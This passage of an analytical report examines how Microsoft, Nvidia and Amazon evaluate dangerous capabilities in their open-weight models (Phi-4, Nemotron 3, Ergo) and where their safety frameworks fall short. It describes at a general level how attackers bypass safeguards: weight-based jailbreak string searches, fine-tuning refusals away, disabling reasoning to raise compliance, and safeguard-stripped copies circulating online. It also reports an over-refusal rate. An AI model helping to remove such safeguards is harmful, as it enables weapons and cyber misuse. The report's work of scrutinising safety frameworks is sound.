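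The GPQA result could count as a jump beyond the frontier only if the frontier excludes reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI had by then introduced. Microsoft left such models out of its main comparison because they cost much more to run. That is fair for a customer choosing a model, but a danger assessment has to include them, and Phi-4 was not at the frontier once they were counted. The published scores also include no test of tool use or long software projects, so they cover only part of what the first stage measures. On this evidence, Phi-4 would probably not have reached the second stage.

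### Phi-4-reasoning and the one-third rule

Four months later, Microsoft turned Phi-4 into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on 1.4 million questions with worked answers from OpenAI's o3-mini (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*). It then made a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with a short round of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems.

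The two models beat Phi-4 by more than 50 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks, by more than 25 on coding, and by 30 to 60 on planning and algorithmic puzzles. Microsoft reported that they approached the performance of the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 48 times as many parameters.

This fine-tuning used 16 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the 10 trillion in Phi-4's pre-training. Under the one-third rule, which Microsoft adopted later, it would have needed more than 3 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many, to count as substantial. By the same rule of thumb, the final training run took about $1.3\times10^{21}$ operations. That is roughly 370 hours on a single H100 chip at maximum speed, or perhaps 1,000 in practice, which would cost around $2,000 if the chip rents for $2 an hour. Writing the worked answers and running the earlier experiments would have cost more.

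The 2025 version of the framework was in force by then, but it's unclear whether it applied to Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft was trying to make the model reason as well as possible, but a model that approaches R1 is not a significant jump beyond the frontier, so Microsoft could reasonably have concluded that the model didn't need a deeper assessment. The report's summary of findings covers reasoning, general benchmarks and the detection of toxic language, but doesn't include a framework grade.

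The example is especially relevant to open weights because anyone who had downloaded Phi-4 could have tried the same thing. They wouldn't have needed OpenAI's model as a teacher, because Abdin and colleagues found that answers from DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, worked about as well as those from o3-mini at its medium setting. A first-stage assessment of Phi-4 in December 2024 would have tested a much weaker reasoner than the one that could be trained from its weights by the following April.

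### Harmful content and dangerous capability

Microsoft tested Phi-4's safety in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o played a user in conversations with Phi-4 and rated the severity of each Phi-4 response from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). Phi-4 produced at least slightly harmful responses in 7.3% of the jailbreak conversations, a lower rate than any of the seven models Microsoft compared it with. The topics included child grooming, conspiracy theories, prejudice and violence against real people, and step-by-step illegal advice. Phi-4 did worse on a test of whether a model will continue a harmful text, where 3.6% of its responses reached a severity of 3 or more, compared with 1.3% for Google's first 7-billion-parameter Gemma.

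In the second, Microsoft's AI Red Team, an internal group that works independently of the developers, spent two weeks trying to provoke bad behaviour by acting as both ordinary and hostile users. It found several problems, and the developers trained the model further to fix them. This continued the cycle of red-teaming and retraining that Microsoft had described for Phi-3. Abdin and colleagues report strong defences against jailbreaks but add that more red-teaming is needed across a wider range of harms.

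The red team's work was far from a worst-case test, as one of its experiments shows. The team used a program to search for strings of characters that made Phi-3 comply with harmful requests, then found that the same strings didn't work on Phi-4. But that search uses the model's weights, so an attacker who has downloaded Phi-4 can run it directly on Phi-4 or fine-tune the refusals away.

Content tests and capability tests can give opposite results for the same model. A refusal counts as a success in a content test, but in a capability test it prevents the tester from finding out what the model can do. If Alder Small, the invented model from earlier, refused every question about viruses, it would do perfectly on a content test even if its weights held enough knowledge to put it over the threshold. A much weaker model that gave useless instructions for a weapon would fail the content test, although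 it posed little danger of this kind. Good content results indicate some protection when a model is hosted, because the developer controls the refusals. Users can tamper with an open model, so its results mainly describe how it responds to those who don't.

Phi-4-reasoning had the same type of safety training. Microsoft gave o3-mini detailed safety guidelines and had it answer sensitive questions, then removed the guidelines and trained Phi-4-reasoning on the answers, so that it would learn the behaviour without the instructions. The model tends to repeat versions of the guidelines in its reasoning, which anyone running it can read. Microsoft writes that researchers are still studying how this affects safety.

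### Later releases and published grades

Microsoft has continued to release open-weight models. Microsoft Research's *Fara-7B* (2025) introduced a small model that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. In March 2026, Microsoft added a Phi model that can interpret images, described in the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026).

The one-third rule is even less likely to cover a model that Microsoft builds from another company's model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original, it sets the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations, about four times the compute used to pre-train Phi-4 from scratch.

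In its transparency report, Microsoft lists open-weight models alongside proprietary ones and states that it applies responsible AI governance to its technology at every level. The chapter on how it develops and releases AI includes no special conditions for publishing weights and no rating under the framework for any model, open or closed. Microsoft also notes there that it published a summary of Phi-4-reasoning's training data, as California law required.

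Grades are also missing from the technical report and model card for a closed model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft trained this reasoning model from scratch and opened it to public preview in August 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on sensitive requests and finds some of the model's largest advantages in the CBRN category. This content test measures whether the model declines dangerous questions while still answering harmless ones. Tests of dangerous capability were "out of scope for this release", according to a passage on independent red-teaming. Another team may have run some, but the sections on safety evaluation and red-teaming report no results from them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety.

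The most likely explanation is that these models never reached the second stage. Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification, but it classifies a model only in the deeper assessment. By the rule of thumb used above, training MAI-Thinking-1 took about $7\times10^{24}$ operations before reinforcement learning, so even this model may have fallen below the European threshold. Microsoft doesn't publish a list of the models it has screened, so outsiders can't tell whether a given Phi model passed the first stage or skipped it.

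### How well general benchmarks screen for danger

Microsoft screens its models because it builds many of them, often for speed and low cost, and wants to save deep assessments for those that need them. General benchmarks are cheap enough to run repeatedly during development, and they require no hazardous material or weapons experts. They would also show a broad jump in ability even if nobody had thought to test for the particular danger it created.

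The method probably gives the right answer for Phi. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an improved version of R1, scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four main biology tests, and o3 was itself rated below High. A 14-billion-parameter Phi model that only approached the original R1 is unlikely to have been more dangerous in biology.

The method is less reliable for stronger or more specialized models, partly because gains in reasoning vary by subject. Abdin and colleagues found smaller gains in biology and chemistry than in mathematics and physics. This is reassuring for Phi-4-reasoning, whose mathematics scores would overstate any danger in biology, but a model trained mainly on biology could be more dangerous than its mathematics scores suggest. The standard for a frontier model also rises as the best models improve, as it does at Google.

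Scores near a threshold can also mislead. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Microsoft found that a model's average over five attempts could differ by 5 to 10 points from one set of attempts to the next. When Microsoft let its reasoning model answer each question many times in parallel, the model beat the ordinary score of o3-mini, its teacher model. Someone running the model on their own computer can do this as many times as their computing power allows, so an average score understates what they could get from it.

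Microsoft wrote in both versions of the framework that it intends to move the first stage towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities as evaluation methods mature. It already has some of the tools and expertise for this, because in the year to mid-2026 it added benchmarks of biology research to its internal testing platform and worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A short multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, like the one Google ran on Gemma 3, would add little work to an open release.

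## Nvidia's Nemotron models and its frontier risk assessment

Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips for training and running AI models, also develops language models called Nemotron. It publishes their weights along with much of the data and software behind them. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) set out the company's safety framework, which applies from August 2025. They describe a general scheme for scoring all of Nvidia's AI products, from shop cameras to chatbots, and add special measures for frontier models. They write that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA".

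### How Nvidia scores a model

Nvidia first gives each product a model risk (MR) score from 1 to 5 during design. It rates the product's intended use, capabilities and level of autonomy separately, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the score. The score determines how much oversight the product gets.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
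| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no particular industry | Object detection, recommendations, translation | Answers requests through an API | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
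| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed risk assessment, approved by the head of the business unit |
| MR5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Detailed risk assessment, approved by an independent committee such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee |

This score determines who has to approve a product, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the product is. Nvidia can assign it before there is a model to test. A model that discovers molecules gets a 3 for capabilities however good it is, even though it might help more with making a chemical weapon than a general chatbot would. Simkin and colleagues admit that such a simple method has reliability problems, but they consider it a better guide to risk than the amount of computing used in training.

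Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in the current generation, shows how the scoring works for an open release. It isn't meant for a particular industry, so it rates MR1 on that criterion. Nvidia built it to run agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks. Whoever downloads it decides how closely people supervise those agents, so its autonomy rating could be as high as MR5. Its capabilities also fit MR5 best, because people can ask it to do almost anything that involves text. Ultra should therefore score MR5 and need the committee's approval, though a more lenient assessor might call its capabilities varied but distinct and rate them MR4.

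Nvidia can lower a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it under narrow conditions and then technically restricting it to those conditions. It can't do this for Ultra, because users who have the weights can remove any restriction.

For a detailed risk assessment, Nvidia lists the hazards of a product and scores each one:

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

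Frequency ranges from 1 to 4. Each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, start faster or are harder to detect or predict. The total is therefore between 1 and 64.

The formula doesn't include the number of people harmed. In the first bracket, which Nvidia calls severity, a sudden, permanent injury to one person would score the maximum of 4, while an epidemic that built up gradually and killed thousands would score 2.5. OpenAI, by contrast, defines severe harm by the number of casualties and the economic damage.

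Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that could spread disinformation. They score the hazard at 49, then bring it down to 5 by blocking harmful prompts, limiting how many requests a user can send and watermarking the output. (The published scale can't produce a 49. The nearest possible score is 48.) Suppose the hazard starts with the highest rating for everything except predictability, which gets a 1:

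$$4\times(2+2)\times(2+1)=48$$

If the three safeguards worked perfectly on a hosted model, they would cut the frequency to 1 and the ratings for speed of onset and detectability to 0.5 each:

$$1\times(2+0.5)\times(0.5+1)=3.75$$

Someone who downloads the same model to spread disinformation can leave out all three safeguards, so the risk from that person is still 48. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce risk when it offers a model for download. They want teams to take the type of release into account, but don't require extra tests or a higher level of approval for downloadable models.

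They also don't give a score above which Nvidia would refuse to release a model, so its framework has no real equivalent of OpenAI's High or Google's critical capability levels. The framework's main distinction is whether a model counts as frontier.

### Exclusion by definition

Under Nvidia's definition, a frontier model must be general-purpose, meaning it can handle many kinds of task that nobody specified in advance, and better than the most advanced existing models. Simkin and colleagues list four hazards such models may present: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The last is unusual in a frontier safety framework. The list omits AI that speeds up AI research, which OpenAI and Google both track.

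Nvidia promises to stress-test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios to find dangerous capabilities that its ordinary list of hazards might miss. If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia will at first give only essential staff access to the weights. It will also stop customers from freely fine-tuning frontier models in NeMo Customizer, its tool for adapting models, unless safeguards are in place.

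Nvidia's definition is narrower than Google's, which includes models that come close to the abilities of Google's other models. Under Nvidia's wording, a model that only equals the best in the world is not a frontier model. Suppose a competitor of Alder, the invented company from earlier, releases a model that beats Alder Large at everything and answers 90 of the 100 virology questions. Alder Large still answers 80, well over Alder's threshold of 70, but it is no longer a frontier model by Nvidia's definition. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leaders would never have a frontier model, however dangerous its models became.

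Simkin and colleagues don't define frontier models consistently. Elsewhere they equate them with MR5, which a model can reach through undefined capabilities or a high level of autonomy alone. Nemotron 3 Ultra would probably be a frontier model by that standard but not by the formal definition. The difference matters because the ordinary assessment relies on known hazards and a known use, which Simkin and colleagues say isn't enough for frontier models.

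### Nemotron's distance from the frontier

Nvidia (2025) announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025 and released Nano, the smallest of its three main sizes, the same day. Super followed in March 2026 and Ultra in June. Nano, Super and Ultra have about 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, but use only about a tenth of them for each token, which makes them cheaper to run. Nemotron 3.5, a set of additions to this generation, includes Lightning, a fast model for routine steps in an agent's work, which came out in August. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) introduced two more, Super VL and Bolt, in October.

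Nvidia's descriptions of how Nemotron compares with frontier models vary. In the 2025 announcement, it suggested that developers divide their work between "frontier-level models and Nemotron", which implies that Nemotron was not frontier-level. By August 2026, Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a reference page on the family, listed "frontier reasoning" among Ultra's purposes. But on the same page, Nvidia makes an economic case for Nemotron, arguing that most of an agent's calls to a model are routine, so speed and cost matter more than ranking first on a leaderboard.

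In December 2026, Amazon (2026) compared its new open model, Ergo, with a dozen others, including Nemotron 3 Ultra. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Ultra scored 3.7% and Ergo 74.2%. The table compares Ultra with the strongest Chinese open model and two closed models on that test and three others.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
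|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 3.7 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 0.0 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 65.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 3.0 | 73.3 | 47.3 | 76.4 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 78.7 | 89.0 | 83.3 | 84.4 |

Amazon has a competing model to promote and ran most of these tests itself, so an unsuitable setup could explain some of Ultra's very low scores. Nvidia reports that Ultra solves 65% to 70% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test. But Ultra does almost as badly on AutomationBench-AA, where the results come from an independent leaderboard. GPT-5.5 was available for testing by May, before Ultra came out, so Ultra was already far behind on these tasks at release. Nvidia's statement that it was not developing frontier models therefore holds for Nemotron 3 under the formal definition.

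These results are also some evidence that Ultra is unlikely to carry out a complicated cyberattack by itself, since it fails at nearly every long programming task. OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it handled long tasks badly, and Ultra seems to have the same weakness.

Coding benchmarks are much less informative about biological weapons, where a novice may mainly need good answers to questions. Ultra is only about five points behind GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA, so it isn't weak at everything. It also has more than four times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, so it probably stores more facts. Outsiders would learn more about Ultra from a biology test than from another coding benchmark.

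Nvidia's definition of a frontier model will matter more for the next generation, Nemotron 4. Nvidia wants Nemotron 4 to challenge the best open models in the world, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information. In December 2026, Nvidia announced that the first of these models, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027 with "frontier accuracy" on agentic tasks. New cybersecurity partners have joined the companies contributing data and expertise to it. If Nemotron 4 matched Kimi K3.1 Pro but not the best closed models, it could be many times better than Ultra at long coding tasks and still fall outside Nvidia's definition. Nvidia could then publish the weights without the stress tests it promises for frontier models, even though cyberattacks are first on its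 list of hazards.

### What Nvidia reports about safety

Nvidia says it stores the relevant data from its risk evaluations in model cards, so an MR score should appear there. The safety information on the *Nemotron 3 Nano* card doesn't include one. In the framework, Simkin and colleagues score only generic examples, not Nemotron models. For instance, they give MR3 to the software that a self-driving car uses to perceive its surroundings. Neither document states who approved Nano's release.

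The safety information on the Nano card is about harmful content. Nvidia used a small filtering model built on Google's Gemma 3 to remove potentially illegal or harmful material from the training data, and scanned the data for child sexual abuse material. It then evaluated Nano with content-safety datasets, but the card gives no results. The card also doesn't mention tests of the model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. In the field for life-critical impact, Nvidia entered "Not Applicable".

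A filter that looks for abusive or illegal content would probably let through an ordinary virology paper, and Nvidia doesn't say in the card whether it also removed technical material of this kind.

Simkin and colleagues recommend a simple test called WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that indicate whether a model has hazardous knowledge. They warn that few public benchmarks measure frontier risks directly and suggest adapting others, for example by using a chemistry benchmark to see whether a model can generate toxic compounds. They say the highest priority before a release goes to garak, a program that tries a large collection of known attacks on a model. Garak shows whether someone can trick a model into misbehaving, which people who have the weights don't need to do.

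The most detailed published results on dangerous requests come from one of Nvidia's partners. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes tests of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on FORTRESS, which has 500 dangerous prompts (about weapons and attacks, for example) and 500 harmless ones that look similar. Lightning's risk score was 25.8 when it reasoned before answering and 56.4 when it didn't (lower is better). Users can therefore make the model considerably more compliant by switching reasoning off, without changing its weights. With further training, Scale AI cut the two scores to 15.3 and 38.1. With reasoning on, the model also refused more of the harmless prompts, 12.5% instead of 8%.

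Like Microsoft's content tests of Phi-4, these results don't show how much Lightning's answers would help an attacker. The model's accuracy on difficult science questions didn't fall after the retraining, which suggests that Scale AI changed the model's willingness to answer but not its knowledge. An attacker could train it in the opposite direction. In a separate experiment, Scale AI trained Bolt to refuse many more requests to profile people by traits such as religion, for about $186 in computing costs.

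Scale AI was working from guidance that Nvidia and Microsoft had published in October 2026. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents the guidance as a shared list of risks, tests and controls for businesses that use open-weight models. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the two companies urge these businesses to check where a model came from and to add their own safety controls. Nvidia and its partners also released a matching set of tests, Model Risk Bench. The guidance and tests should help companies that want to use Nemotron responsibly. They do little about people who download a model to misuse it, and only Nvidia can decide whether to publish the weights.

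### Publishing the data and training methods too

By August 2026, Nvidia had published, in addition to model weights, more than 10 trillion tokens of pre-training data, about 50 million examples from later stages of training and 55 reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a set of tasks with software that lets a model attempt them and grades the result. Nvidia also publishes its recipes (the settings and code needed to repeat the training) and the exact prompts and scoring rules behind its benchmark results.

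Nvidia's *Can You Audit an AI Model for Security Vulnerabilities?* argues that open weights and related materials let auditors see more than an API alone does. That is right, and the training data is particularly useful. Researchers can check whether test questions leaked into it. They can also train two small models, one with the biology papers and one without, and compare what each knows about pathogens. OpenAI couldn't isolate the effect of biology training data when it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, because the two models differed in other ways. An outside team would also have to build its own training system to repeat OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, but could start from Nvidia's to do the same with Nemotron.

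The licence for the main pre-training datasets limits some of this work. Nvidia must approve each request for access, and users may use the data only internally, to train their own AI systems. They may not share it or keep it for any other purpose, and Nvidia can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. Read literally, these terms allow the experiment with two small models but don't allow a researcher to download the text just to search it for hazardous material. Most of the data from later training stages has a much more permissive licence.

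The same materials help people who want to make a model more dangerous. OpenAI used in-house training software for its worst-case test, but Nvidia gives away software for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with working examples for Nemotron. An attacker could replace some harmless tasks with dangerous ones and keep the rest of the recipe. Mixing in some of the original training data would help the model keep its general skills. The attacker would still need computing power, specialist material and a reliable way to grade the model's answers, and in biology the last two are probably the hardest to get.

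Nvidia's training tools also work with other companies' open models. An attacker could use them, and some of Nvidia's data, on a stronger model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might benefit more than Nemotron would. Nvidia assesses its products one at a time, and an assessment of Nemotron's own abilities wouldn't reveal this risk.

Simkin and colleagues discuss Nvidia's free tools almost entirely as ways to make AI safer, such as by filtering prompts or cleaning up training data. They don't consider how publishing data, recipes and environments might make misuse easier. They recognise that people could fine-tune a model to perform dangerous tasks or refuse less often, so they plan to restrict fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer. But the restriction covers only frontier models in that one tool, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune Nemotron using the free software instead.

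Nvidia is unusually well placed to run a worst-case test that others could check. It could use its public recipes to fine-tune Nemotron for biology or hacking, keep the dangerous training material private and publish the scores. Outside researchers with their own specialist data could then repeat the procedure on the same model with the same software.

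## Amazon's Ergo and the Frontier Model Safety Framework

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model built for programming and for agents that carry out long tasks. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Gemma and Phi are small, and Nemotron 3 Ultra is far behind the best closed models at long tasks, so their developers had some reason to assume that these models were not dangerous. This is harder to assume about Ergo because, by Amazon's own measurements, it is better at software work than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

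Amazon's safety framework requires the company to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Amazon has published evaluations of two closed models under the framework, but no similar report on Ergo was known one week after its release.

### How Ergo compares with closed models

Amazon based its main test on software tasks from its own businesses, which range from retail to chip design, and kept the data out of Ergo's training. Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks, 10 points more than GPT-5.5 and 25 more than Opus 4.8, but 20 fewer than Opus 5.5, Anthropic's current Opus model. The table gives percentage scores on this test and six others.

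| Test | Ergo | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's software tasks | 65.4 | 55.3 | 40.8 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's longest tasks | 20.5 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 44.9 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 13.1 | 20.8 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 24.5 | 6.4 | 16.9 | 42.9 | 57.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
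| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 90.8 |

Amazon published results from twelve tests. Ergo outscored GPT-5.5 on every one and Opus 4.8 on all but GDPval-AA, where the two were almost level. But it scored lower than both current models on most of the tests, often by a wide margin.

Amazon designed three of the tests and ran most of the others itself, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution. But on AutomationBench-AA, an independent leaderboard, Ergo leads the previous generation by more than 20 points. Ergo compares less well on a broader index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where it scores 38 and the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, according to Gupta in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. Peter DeSantis, who runs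 Amazon's model and chip teams, said Ergo was "not quite as good as the latest generation closed weight models".

Ergo's size limits who can run it. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four Nvidia GB300 chips or eight B200 chips, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the release. Gupta puts the price of a suitable server at $400,000 to $500,000. Home computers that can run Gemma 4 can't run Ergo, but an attacker could rent the hardware. At an illustrative price of $5 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $960 a day. That would be a small expense for the attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss, who had a seven-figure budget.

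### Amazon's three thresholds

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in connection with the Paris AI summit of February 2025. METR commented on it during its development. The framework sets one critical capability threshold for each of three dangers.

A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can instruct a non-expert well enough for them to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It crosses the cyberattack threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The AI research threshold is the most distant, because a model has to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

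Amazon's weapons threshold appears to be higher than OpenAI's High threshold, because it requires enough help for a non-expert to succeed reliably, while High requires only meaningful help to a novice. A model could therefore be too dangerous for OpenAI to release openly under its framework and still be below Amazon's threshold.

For weapons and cyberattacks, Amazon counts only the help that a model gives beyond "other publicly available research or tools". The framework gives internet search as an example of an existing tool but doesn't specify whether other companies' AI models count. This could decide whether Ergo crosses the threshold, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public and beats Ergo on eight of Amazon's twelve tests. If Kimi counts, Ergo might add little to what an attacker already has, and Amazon could find it below the threshold even if it would greatly help a novice who had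 only a search engine. Otherwise, Amazon has to compare Ergo with search engines and textbooks, which makes the threshold much easier to cross.

OpenAI and Google avoid this ambiguity by using fixed points of comparison. Under the looser reading of Amazon's wording, the thresholds would rise whenever any company released a stronger open model.

### What must happen before deployment

Amazon promises to run "maximal capability evaluations" on its frontier models before deploying them, to find the limits of what each model can do in the three areas. The framework has no preliminary screening stage like Google's or Microsoft's.

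Amazon lists three evaluation methods and expects to need more than one in most cases. Automated benchmarks put fixed sets of questions or tasks to the model. In expert red-teaming, specialists from inside and outside the company try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies measure what the model adds to a person's own abilities. In a typical study, researchers would give two groups of novices the same planning exercise and let both search the internet, but only one group could use the model. If the group without the model completed 30% of the steps correctly and the group with it completed 45%, the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

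If a model reaches a threshold, the testing team must report this to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the executive in charge of the model's developers. Amazon then adds safeguards and runs a second round of tests to see whether they work, for example whether they stop malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous capability. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and consider the results when deciding whether to launch. If the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon may not deploy the model until it has better ones.

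Although the framework's main text doesn't define a frontier model, Amazon would find it hard to argue that Ergo is exempt. The company calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model" in its announcement, and the team that built it is named Frontier Model Research. Amazon has also described the framework as requiring a risk assessment before every release.

### Open weights and fine-tuning in the framework

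The framework's rules on thresholds, testing and safeguards don't mention open weights. Amazon wrote the rules for models that it would host, as its list of safeguards shows. Most of these safeguards, including content filters, incident response and protection of the weights against unauthorized access, don't work once a model's weights are published.

Two of the safeguards do stay with a downloaded model. Amazon removes some hazardous material from its training data and trains its models to behave safely. It also says it trains them to resist "malicious customer fine-tuning" that would undermine this safety training. The framework doesn't discuss other people changing a model anywhere else. The word "customer" suggests that Amazon was thinking of businesses that fine-tune a model through its cloud service, where it can check their data and close their accounts. Someone with a copy of the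 weights avoids those checks, and known defenses against such fine-tuning are easy to reverse.

Amazon also doesn't specify whether a maximal capability evaluation includes fine-tuning the model for dangerous tasks. The stated purpose suggests it should, at least for an open release, because the outer limit of an open model's capabilities includes what people can get it to do by changing its weights. On this reading, the framework already requires a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. But Amazon could comply with the text as written by benchmarking and red-teaming only an unmodified model.

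### The evaluations of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon promises in the framework to publish information about a frontier model's safety evaluation "in connection with the launch", for instance in the model's documentation. It had gone further for its closed Nova models by publishing separate reports.

The first, in July 2025, covered Nova Premier, a large model that processes text, images and video. Amazon assessed it against all three thresholds with automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, and concluded that it was safe to release.

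*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) described a second evaluation. Amazon applied the framework to Nova 2.0 Lite even though it was a lighter model. Krishna and colleagues call it one of the most capable reasoning models in its series. Google, by contrast, published no dangerous-capability results for Gemma 4.

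Amazon also has specialized outside firms and academics red-team its frontier models for CBRN capabilities, according to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which companies describe their own safety practices. In that entry, Amazon refers readers to the Nova Premier evaluation.

A report on Ergo may still follow. Amazon announced the Nova 2 family on 2 December 2025 (Axios, *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips*, 2025), and the evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite appeared the following month. A similar delay for Ergo would put its report in early 2027.

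A delay of this length matters more for an open model, because people will have had Ergo's weights for weeks before they can read a January report on it. Amazon could avoid this by publishing the evaluation before the weights, or at least on the same day, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss study.

It is also unclear who would write the report. Krishna and colleagues worked in the Amazon Nova Responsible AI group, while Ergo came from the Frontier Model Research team. The framework applies across the company, so Amazon has the same obligations whichever team develops a model, but the earlier reports don't show that the newer team follows the same practice.

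### What Amazon published with Ergo

In December 2026, searches of the web, the news and research preprints found no dangerous-capability evaluation of Ergo, no technical report on it, and no version of the framework newer than the one described above. The launch coverage was mostly about business. For example, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) discusses whether customizable models can help companies control their AI costs.

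This doesn't show that Amazon skipped the tests. The framework requires Amazon to run them before launch and review the results internally, but a short passage in the model's documentation would fulfil its promise about publication. The most likely places for that passage are the two model cards, one on Hugging Face and one for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. KIberblick lists both cards and the licence among its sources and reports no weapons or hacking results. But it was advising businesses on the licence and running costs, so it could easily have left them out.

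Amazon's public reasons for opening Ergo were commercial. Gupta reports that Matt Wood, chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, said there was no competitive American open-weight model and that many customers wanted more control over their AI. These are reasonable grounds for wanting to publish a model, but they are irrelevant to whether it is below the framework's thresholds.

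### The licence and the altered copies

Ergo's licence allows people to run, change and sell the model, subject to an acceptable use policy. The policy bans uses such as fraud and attacks on other people's computer systems, and forbids users from deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. KIberblick reported on 2 December, the day after the release, that copies with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Anyone who uses them is breaking the licence, but Amazon has no technical way to stop them.

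A test of how often the released Ergo refuses dangerous requests would therefore have been out of date within a day. It would still apply to the model that law-abiding companies use, but not to the copies an attacker would choose.

Amazon's published answers about the licence, as summarized in KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*, allow users to fine-tune Ergo's safety behaviour for purposes such as content moderation, where a model has to read abusive text without refusing. Users may not deliberately bypass Amazon's safety training. KBY Technologies regards this restriction as a statement of intent more than a control, since Amazon can't see a model on someone else's servers. The distinction is also hard to apply, because a copy trained not to refuse abusive text for a moderation team may produce it more readily for anyone else.

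Amazon also makes whoever runs the weights responsible for testing the model and adding suitable guardrails. OpenAI similarly left some safeguards to developers building on gpt-oss. This division of work is sensible for ordinary harms, because a hospital, for example, knows better than Amazon how its staff will use a model. Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to users when Ergo contributes to important decisions in areas such as medicine, credit or hiring. But leaving safeguards to whoever runs the model can't replace the tests in Amazon's framework, because an attacker who downloads Ergo won't add them.

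Ergo's licence could give Amazon some control over misuse, because companies that sell access to the model through an API need a separate agreement if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million in a year. KIberblick and KBY Technologies describe this as a commercial condition, but Amazon could also use the agreements to require large hosts to watch for abuse. Smaller hosts and people who run their own copies would not be covered.

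Amazon runs Ergo itself on Bedrock and uses automated abuse detection there. The model is also available without this monitoring, and people who want to misuse it have an obvious reason to choose the unmonitored version.

### Why coding scores don't settle the danger

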